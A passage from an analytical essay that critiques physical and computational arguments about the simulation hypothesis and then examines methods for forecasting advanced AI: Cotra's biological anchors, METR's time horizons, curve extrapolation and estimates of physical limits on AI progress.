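| Low-resolution Earth | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ J | Two minutes of the sun's output |

The first two simulations model detail down to the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect present theories to fail. Vazza rejects both because they would need too much energy, and adds that the Earth simulation would need about the same amount again for every step forward in time.

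He based the resolution of the third on neutrinos, particles that pass through the whole planet almost without interacting. The IceCube detector at the South Pole has recorded neutrinos with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. Vazza argues that the simulation must represent the Earth's interior at least that finely. Storing the data is then cheap, but following the neutrinos requires time steps of 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so each bit needs about 2.4 × 10³¹ operations per simulated second. The smallest black hole that could hold the data would manage between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second. One simulated second would therefore take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds come to 1.3 million.)

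Vazza concludes that even this simulation is impossible, which is too strong. A larger computer has more energy per bit, so it can change each bit faster. To keep up with real time, the simulation needs about 4 × 10⁸² operations per second, and the Margolus–Levitin bound allows that for a computer with the mass-energy of 37 suns. His much larger power requirement, at least 10⁶⁶ watts, assumes that every operation dissipates at least Landauer's minimum energy. Reversible logic could avoid most of that loss. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but known limits on speed don't forbid it. The simulation also doesn't need to run in real time, because the people inside couldn't notice a delay.

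A more serious difficulty is that Bostrom never proposed simulating the Earth's interior. To satisfy IceCube's scientists, a simulator has to produce only the flashes of light in their detector, with the right statistics. In a footnote, Vazza already lets the simulator feed astronomers invented data about the rest of the universe, which takes modest extra computing. He would need to explain why it couldn't also invent the neutrino data.

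Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. Their essay, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, makes the same objection. According to the essay, Vazza briefly considers a simulation that produces only people's experiences, and suggests that it would quickly come to need as many resources as a simulated planet once many people did experiments and compared results. The essay objects that he asserts this without showing it. Vazza (2026) answered on Mastodon that the two sides could keep telling each other "you miss the point" forever, and that he stood by his view.

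*Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports a better objection to shortcuts, from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. Small-scale processes affect large ones, so a program that leaves out the small ones usually gets the large ones wrong. Climate models, for example, can't represent everything that happens within a few tens of kilometres, and scientists have to correct their approximations against real observations. A simulator would need a program that could predict what people are about to look at and fill it in without contradicting anything they have already seen. Bostrom answers that a superintelligent AI could invent the details and repair any inconsistencies.

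Nobody has described a program that would simulate a convincing world, so we don't know how much computation one would need, and the possible range is enormous. Bostrom estimates that simulating the brains of everyone who has ever lived would take at most about 10³⁷ operations, while Vazza's low-resolution Earth needs 4 × 10⁸² for a single second.

### Unprovable statements and running programs

In 2017 newspapers reported that the physicists Ringel and Kovrizhin had proved we don't live in a simulation. They had studied quantum systems that ordinary computers seem unable to simulate efficiently. The general difficulty is that fully describing 300 electron spins takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Aaronson rejected the newspapers' conclusion in *Because you asked*, and Bostrom points out that the simulators could use quantum computers.

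In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make the more ambitious claim that no algorithm could produce our universe. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, meaning a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. They expect this system to be consistent and able to express ordinary arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable, and Alfred Tarski proved that it cannot define truth for its own language.

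Faizal and colleagues also use a theorem by Gregory Chaitin but misstate it. Chaitin showed that for each such system there is a number L such that the system can't prove, for any particular string of digits, that its shortest description is longer than L. They take this to mean that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable. But if n is a very long random number, "n = n" is very complex and easy to prove.

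They then add a "truth predicate" to the theory. This label marks the unprovable truths as true, and no algorithm could generate it. They claim that nature contains something corresponding to this label. They conclude that "our universe is definitely not a simulation", because a simulation runs on an algorithm and so could reproduce only the computable part of physics.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can run a set of rules without proving anything about them. His example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. No program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. Yet a laptop can calculate each successive generation of any finite pattern until it runs out of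 memory. Undecidability limits what an observer can predict about the game but doesn't prevent a computer from running it.

For Faizal and colleagues to be right, some physical process would have to answer an undecidable question to take its next step. Computer scientists call this hypercomputation, and nobody has found an example in nature. Redden's comment is a short preprint by a single independent author, but the distinction is standard and I see no answer to it in the original paper.

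Faizal and colleagues cite real theorems about matter as evidence. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible model of a material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But that theorem concerns infinitely large samples, and a computer could in principle calculate the energy levels of any finite block. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) points out more generally that experimenters could not measure the undecidable properties physicists have found. He adds that nobody has proposed an experiment whose outcome could not be computed from complete information about the starting conditions. Hypercomputation would also be hard to recognise, because an experimenter only has a finite list of results, and for any finite list there is an ordinary program that prints it.

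### A universe that simulates itself

In his own work, Wolpert examines what follows if nature is computable, using two assumptions. The physical Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, could calculate the future value of anything we can measure. The reverse thesis is that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program. Wolpert proves that a universe that obeys the reverse thesis can simulate any universe that obeys the physical Church–Turing thesis. A universe that obeys both can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation.

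Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a program can reconstruct its own code and then calculate with it. A computer can therefore work with a complete description of itself without storing an endless series of descriptions, each inside the one before. Programmers do this on a small scale when they write programs that print their own text. Such a program contains a template and an instruction to fill the template with a copy of the template, so it doesn't need to store a second copy of its whole text.

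In Wolpert's case, the simulated universe runs behind the original, and the people in it could not detect the delay by any experiment. He thinks it would be meaningless to ask which copy of you is the real one. He also considers simulators who encrypt the computation so that only someone with the key can read it. If they lost the key, our universe would continue, but nobody outside could observe it.

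Vazza's finding that the visible universe lacks the energy to simulate itself doesn't contradict Wolpert's proof, because Wolpert's computers can always add more memory. A computer in our universe probably couldn't, since the accelerating expansion appears to leave any civilisation with a finite supply of energy. Wolpert says he has not asked whether our physics permits such a computer. His proof removes a logical objection to self-simulation but gives no reason to think it happens.

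He also uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can always decide correctly whether any given program has some interesting behaviour. Many general questions about which universes simulate which are therefore undecidable. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) also conjectures that the problem of proving our own universe to be a simulation is undecidable. But these theorems rule out one method that works for infinitely many cases, so they don't show that people in one particular universe could never find out whether it is simulated.

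### Looking for traces

Physicists already simulate tiny pieces of the universe. To calculate the effects of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, they replace space with a grid of points less than 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what we would notice if our universe were a simulation that used the simplest version of this method.

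A grid can't carry waves much shorter than the distance between its points, so it puts a maximum on the energy of any particle, roughly

E = ħc / b

where b is the spacing. Astronomers have recorded cosmic rays, particles that reach us from space, with energies around 10²⁰ electronvolts. The spacing therefore can't be much more than 10⁻²⁷ metres, which is still some 60 million times the Planck length. The magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, gave them a limit nearly 3,000 times weaker.

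A grid also has preferred directions, as a chessboard does. If the spacing were close to the limit, the highest-energy cosmic rays would arrive in a pattern that reflected the shape of the grid. If the spacing were much finer, nobody would see the pattern, because protons with that much energy lose energy in collisions with the background radiation from the Big Bang before the grid affects them.

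Beane and colleagues acknowledge that their test is weak. Physicists routinely use improved grids that hide most of these effects, so only very early or crude simulations would show them. Bostrom thinks a uniform grid over the whole universe would be an absurd waste of computing. A grid with a spacing of 10⁻²⁷ metres would need about 10¹⁶¹ points to cover the visible universe, which Vazza calculates could hold only 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits. Finding a grid pattern would not prove the hypothesis either, since space might have a grid-like structure that nobody made.

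The search is still worthwhile because it also tests whether the laws of physics are the same in every direction, as relativity requires. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) recommend that all searches of this sort serve a second purpose like this. Their review of technosignatures, which are observable signs of technology beyond our own, includes a section on the simulation hypothesis. They warn that the catalogue as a whole mixes mature proposals with speculative ones.

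The physicist Melvin Vopson has proposed a different kind of trace. His "second law of infodynamics" holds that the information entropy of a system stays the same or falls over time, whereas ordinary entropy rises. He measures information entropy with Claude Shannon's formula

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is how often each symbol occurs. A genetic sequence that uses its four letters equally often has an H of 2 bits per letter, and one that uses them unequally has less. Vopson found that H fell as the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, and he also cited magnetic data storage and the arrangement of electrons in atoms. He compared the supposed law to the way programmers compress data, and took it as support for the simulation hypothesis.

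The examples have ordinary explanations. Enzymes in human cells often change the letter C in the virus's genetic material to U. Because U was already the most common letter, these changes make the mix of letters less even. Magnetic records fade because heat disturbs them, as the second law of thermodynamics predicts. Even if a law of this kind held, it would be weak evidence for a programmer, because any universe with a few simple, symmetrical laws would be easy to compress.

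### Whose physics the evidence describes

Vazza, Vopson and Bostrom all rely on observations made inside our universe. Birch objects that Bostrom's simulation argument uses these observations selectively. It requires that we have good evidence about what computers can do but lack good evidence that we have biological brains. Both beliefs come from the same sciences, and Birch sees no good reason to keep one and suspend the other.

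The objection also applies to Vazza, who uses measured constants, the Earth's mass and recorded neutrinos to work out what the simulators could compute. If we are simulated, those measurements describe the simulation, and the simulators' physics might be different. Vazza explored this possibility by generating a million imaginary universes, varying six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over 20 orders of magnitude. In some of them, the low-resolution Earth could run in real time on the equivalent of one nuclear reactor's power. His result therefore rules out, at most, detailed simulations by beings whose physics resembles ours.

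Bostrom's reply to the objection considers two cases. If we are in a simulation, then simulations exist and his third proposition, that we are simulated, is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable and the original argument goes through. Let q be the probability that we are simulated, and e the probability that at least one of the three propositions is true if we are not. The total probability that at least one is true is

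q + (1 − q)e

With q at 0.2 and e at 0.9, the total is 0.92. Doubt about our evidence can't lower the total below e, because if the evidence misleads us, the conclusion is true anyway. Vazza can't use the same reply, since his conclusion is false if the evidence misleads us.

The reply protects only the claim that at least one proposition is true. Someone arguing that we are probably simulated has to start from reliable evidence about computers, infer that most people like us are simulated, and then doubt that their own evidence is reliable. Birch can object that a person with reliable evidence also has reliable evidence of having a biological brain. Weatherson and Bostrom disagree about whether that person's evidence is better than a simulated person's.

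Vazza can defend his use of our physics, since ancestor-simulations copy the simulators' own past and the simulators' physics should therefore resemble ours. Bostrom also relies on our physics to estimate how fast the simulators' computers run, so Vazza can fairly use it to estimate the resources they would need. But the dispute then returns to how much of the world a simulator has to compute, where Vazza's case is weakest.

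### What remains testable

*The Slowdown Theorem* argues that the hypothesis "the universe is a computer simulation", with nothing further specified, has no predictive power and can only be fitted to observations after they are made. This criticism is fair if the simulators could have any physics, run any program and edit memories. Versions that specify more about the simulators' methods can be contradicted by observations. For example, a uniform, unimproved grid with a spacing much above 10⁻²⁷ metres conflicts with the cosmic rays astronomers have already recorded.

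Neukart and colleagues propose that we build simulated universes, wait for their inhabitants to build more, and study how the whole chain behaves. This would show what simulations are like when they run on our physics, but to infer anything about beings who might be simulating us, we would have to assume that their physics is similar to ours.

Direct evidence that we are simulated is easy to imagine. Bostrom's example is a window that pops up in front of you with a message saying that you live in a simulation and a link for more information. He doubts that any simple experiment could settle the question in the near future, but notes that evidence about civilisations bears on it indirectly. Suppose someone with a third of their credence on each of his three propositions learns that civilisations like ours nearly always survive to technological maturity. This rules out the first proposition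 and raises their credence that we are simulated from a third to a half. If they learned instead that some unavoidable hazard destroys almost every civilisation before that stage, their credence that we are simulated would fall close to zero.

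## Dating advanced AI by extending trends

Most forecasters expect human-level AI to come before any star-powered computer. To estimate when it will arrive, a forecaster chooses a quantity to represent it, such as computing power, decides how much is needed, perhaps as much as a brain has, and extends the trend until it reaches that target. As with the growth of humanity's power use, the wait is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each one takes.

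If a quantity grows tenfold a year and the true target is 100 times higher than the forecaster thought, the target will be reached two years later than forecast, however distant the original date was. An error in the doubling time, by contrast, changes the whole wait in proportion, so it shifts forecasts of distant events the most.

### Kurzweil's 2029

Erdil recounts that in 1999 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs around 10¹⁶ operations per second, combined this with Moore's law, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Moore's law is the trend of transistor counts on chips doubling about every two years, and people also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing.

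The date depends heavily on the doubling time. A personal computer of 1999 did about 10⁹ operations per second and had to become roughly ten million times faster to match a brain, which takes a little over 23 doublings. By this rough estimate, that happens in 2022 if speed doubles every 12 months, in 2034 if it doubles every 18 months, and in 2045 if it doubles every 24 months. Kurzweil was near the fast end, expecting a $1,000 computer to match a brain by about 2020. He thought the software would take until 2029, so the last nine years of his forecast came from a judgement about software rather than from the price curve.

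The estimate of the brain's computing power can move the date just as far. With Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, the date based on an 18-month doubling time moves from 2034 to 2024. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would move the date to between 2054 and 2059.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the same method much more carefully in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI with an effect at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. She estimated when somebody could afford to train such a system, so her target was a total amount of computation in FLOP, while Kurzweil's was a speed. Because nobody knows the right total, she took six guesses from biology and weighted them.

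| Anchor | What it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computing a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks that last hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks that last weeks or years | 15% |
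| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing in the nervous systems of our ancestors and the animals around them | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The raw lifetime figure is about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought AI in 2020 learned much less efficiently than children do, so she raised her median for this anchor to about 10²⁸. The evolution figure is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on roughly 10²⁵ FLOP/s of animal brain activity, mostly in tiny worms, over about a billion years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, gives 10⁴⁵ for the evolution anchor, which is also Erdil's upper limit on evolution's computing.

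The forecast also depends on the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The retrospective reports that Cotra's assumptions came to about 3.6-fold growth a year, while Epoch AI's later measurements came to 10.7-fold. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The table extends growth from that figure at each rate.

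| Target in 2020 terms | Reached at 3.6× a year | Reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime anchor, as adjusted) | 2029 | 2025 |
| 10³⁵ (12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3) | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution anchor) | 2052 | 2037 |
| 10⁴⁵ (the higher evolution figure) | 2060 | 2041 |

Cotra's full model put the median in the early 2050s, later than the date in the middle row, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades. Adding four orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor delays its date by four to eight years, and that anchor had only a tenth of the weight. Changing the growth rate moves the date in the middle row by ten years.

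Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured rate was about 200%. Her main source was a single paper on image-recognition programs, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress because people had optimised directly for this narrow test. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet used up the easy improvements. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two such numbers, although he had worried more about Moore's law.

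At the measured 3.6-fold yearly growth in raw computing, a leading training run would use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 2 × 10²⁶ in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, is higher, at about 5 × 10²⁶. These runs are well past the raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴, yet no system can do everything an adult can, which supports Cotra's decision to raise that anchor. Because she stated her anchors for the algorithms of 2020, a fairer comparison also counts software progress since then. With that included, the trend's 2025 run is equivalent to about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP and its 2026 run to about 1.5 × 10²⁹, slightly above the adjusted lifetime anchor and some 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

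In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her dates earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

Putting Epoch AI's growth figures into a successor of Cotra's model gives a date of 2030 for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a success for the method because the corrected date is close to what many forecasters now believe, but transformative AI has not arrived, so this only compares one forecast with others. Cotra's original definition implies that the world economy would grow by 20 to 30% a year, and by that definition a date around 2050 could still turn out to be right. Her assumption about growth in the model's inputs has already failed, because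 it covered years that have now passed. Her range of dates was also too narrow, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, attributed this to her using single values for growth rates that she should have treated as uncertain.

### How long a task AI can finish

Many forecasters now extend a measurement of what AI systems can do instead of the computing that goes into them. In January, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a revised set of "time horizons". METR gives each model a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for it. It then fits a curve to the model's results,

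P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long an AI can work on its own.

The horizon's doubling time depends on which models the trend includes. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a horizon of 320 minutes.

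| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 48× | 256 hours (six working weeks) |
| 2023 | 131 days | 330× | 1,760 hours (under one working year) |
| 2024 | 89 days | 5,300× | 28,000 hours (14 working years) |

AI would reach a horizon of one working month about 14 months after Opus 4.5 on the fastest trend and 32 months after it on the slowest. These dates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's earlier task set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which implies about 1,070-fold growth in three years instead of 5,300-fold.

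The measurements at the top of the range are the weakest. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 had estimated times. In a March post, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within about a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks probably rank among the longest partly because somebody overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower the newest results by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

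Failures on easy tasks can also lengthen a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to 9 hours when METR replaced the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Failures on such easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% for longer. No task in the set took more than 30 hours, so there was little data on long tasks to correct this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

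In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6 made her forecast look much too low within weeks. But the 95% confidence interval for that result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the low end Opus 4.6 would be no better than Opus 4.5. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

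Later analyses disagree about how far to trust the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's calculation and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%. A systematic error could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. The check can't rule out errors that grow with task length, which could arise if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

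Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an error that does depend on task length. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so the 89-day trend starts in the easier range, which may explain some of its speed.

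The trend may also have steepened since January. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's finding that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that most of the increase probably came from Anthropic using AI in its own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders can't check the figure.

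METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Opus 4.6 had reached 50% on METR's 12-hour tasks by February. The models differ, but the gap is large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work widens every month. OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement, but a forecast of when research will be automated should start from the lower performance on real tasks.

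### Curves that agree about the past

All these calculations assume exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same. An S-shaped or logistic curve begins in the same way and then levels off at a ceiling K:

growth rate = r (1 − x / K)

where x is the present value and r is the starting rate. When x is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than on an exponential, and no realistic measurement would notice that.

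Growth can also be faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Mathematicians call the simplest curves of this type hyperbolic. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted one to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. His best fit goes to infinity in 2047. Since output can't be infinite, he took this as a sign that growth on this pattern must break down somewhere. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson had fitted a similar history with a sequence of exponentials for hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the last. He thought this weakly suggested that within a century the economy might start doubling in days. On his account, a trend can hold steady for centuries and then give way to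 a much faster one, with little sign of the change in the earlier data.

The table extends four curves from a horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling time of about four months.

| Curve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 115 hours | 510 | 890 |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 100,000 hours | 128 | 1,010 | 7,600 |
| Exponential | 128 | 1,020 | 8,200 |
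| Each doubling 10% quicker | 167 | 6,600 | 60 million |

After one year, the curves' highest value is less than one and a half times their lowest. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone spanned a factor of 12, so such noisy measurements could not have identified the right curve by then. After three years, the values range from 890 hours to about 30,000 working years.

METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also rejected a logistic fit, because it had seen no sign of slowing and small changes in early data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but they aren't evidence that there is none. The doubling time is shorter when measured from 2023 than from 2019, and shorter still from 2024, which is consistent with faster-than-exponential growth.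 A single increase in pace would produce the same pattern, and one may have happened around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computing before they answered.

### Trends and first principles

Erdil describes two ways of forecasting AI. One extrapolates from what AI systems can already do. The other uses first principles to estimate how hard a task is, from things like how much computing the brain does and how much training data is available. He thinks the first is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, and the second is much better for tasks it can't do or does very badly.

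Erdil's examples against extrapolation are mostly from economics. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency, and learning systems soon proved this wrong. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The calculation multiplies the 20% of tasks that language models could affect by the 23% of those tasks that are worth automating, then by the productivity gain on each, and comes to about 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for better versions of today's language models, but he objects that over a decade most of the gains should come from abilities that today's models lack.

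In his own forecast, from March 2025, Erdil noted that AI developers could already match a brain's running speed, its lifetime computing and, for most tasks, its training data, but lacked an equally good learning method. He assumed that the total computing needed to find one lay somewhere between what AI research had already used, which he put at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. If the total grew 1,000-fold by 2030, research would cross three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, giving a 16 to 20% chance of finding the method by then. He halved the 20% to allow for errors in the model, but thought the resulting 10% was probably too low because developers could make up for a worse method by using more computing.

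The calculation is easy to check, but it also depends on a trend. The 1,000-fold increase by 2030 extrapolates the growth of computing, as Cotra's and Kurzweil's models did. Only the target comes from first-principles reasoning. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. With Cotra's 10⁴¹ as the upper end instead of 10⁴⁵, the chance before halving becomes 20 to 27%.

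Other people reasoning from first principles get very different answers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probabilities of ten steps to transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. These included 60% for inventing the algorithms, 16% for running them below $25 an hour, 60% for cheap and capable robots and 70% for avoiding delay by regulation. Multiplying all ten gives a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Their answer differs from Erdil's partly because his human-level AI needs no robots or mass production, and partly because they think the brain does at least 100,000 times as much computing as he assumes. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing are much closer to Erdil's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The steps would have to average about 79% each to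 reach even 10%. They defend the method by arguing that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, and that no plausible route skips a step.

METR's newest results include tasks of the kind for which Erdil recommends reasoning from first principles. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A forecaster can't date that ability by extending its own record, because a record of only zeros has no trend to extend.

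## Estimating how far AI could go from physical limits

When AI's record on a task is too short to extend, a forecaster can ask how much room for improvement remains. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to estimate this for AI as a whole in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI. They measured the remaining room in orders of magnitude of effective compute, considering better software, better chips and more chips, and left out anything people might do to slow progress.

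| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Counted from | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | A future GPT-6 | The computing a brain does in 30 years; guesses about how far machines could outdo the brain |
| Chip technology | 6 | Chips of early 2025 | Landauer's limit; a guess of ten erasures per FLOP |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | AI's electricity use in early 2025 | Sunlight that people could collect on Earth; an assumed share for AI |
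| Chip production with the whole sun | 9 more | Solar power on Earth | The sun's output |

The total is 24 orders of magnitude with energy collected on Earth and 33 with all the sun's energy.

### Room for better software

The software estimate compares the computing used to train an AI with the computing a person's brain does while learning. By age 30, a brain has done about 10²⁴ FLOP if it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-6 would be as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-2, which they took to mean a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. If GPT-6 had roughly an adult's abilities, it would have used 100,000 times as much computing as a person to acquire them, so matching the brain would improve training efficiency by 5 orders of magnitude.

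They then added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, evolution found the brain's learning method by blind search, and brains work within biological limits that don't apply to computers. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

None of these inputs is a physical constant. The 10²⁴ figure depends on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, and his main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a lifetime total between 10²² and 10²⁶. With Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the total is at least 10²⁹ and the machine has no gap to close.

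The 10²⁹ figure is an extrapolation. OpenAI has since released a model called GPT-6 Astra, but developers have published little about training runs since 2024. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and those of 2028 at 2 × 10²⁸. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the supply of chips would allow a training run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030. The estimate depends on how much computing it takes to train the first system with an adult's abilities, whatever its name. The table shows how many orders of magnitude separate that system's training from human learning.

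| Training run of the first such system | Brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁸ | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10²⁹ | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 × 10³⁰ | 8.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

A smaller training run leaves less room for improvement, because it means software is already closer to the brain's efficiency. Including the 4 to 12 orders of magnitude from improving on the brain, the total for software could be from 5 to 21.

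A later paper from the same organisation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), used 10²⁸ FLOP and a total of 6 to 16. It called the gains beyond human learning "a massive remaining uncertainty". There must be some limit, since a fixed computer can run only a finite number of different programs and one of them must be the best, but nobody knows how to calculate how good that program would be.

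### Room for better and more chips

The chip estimate relies more on physics. At room temperature and with ten bit erasures per FLOP, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips of early 2025 reach about 10¹³, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude. The gap is 4.5 orders if a FLOP takes a thousand erasures, and reversible computing could make it larger than 6.5.

Epoch AI estimated that the current way of making chips leaves room for a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency, which covers only about 2 of these orders of magnitude. There is no example in nature of efficiency beyond that. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, only five times better than the chips. So on these estimates AI is far behind the brain in learning efficiency but not in energy efficiency.

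To estimate how far chip production could grow, Davidson and colleagues looked at energy. They estimated that data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. AI's share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%, and solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together these would increase the energy available to AI by a factor of 300,000, and collecting all the sun's energy would multiply it by a further billion.

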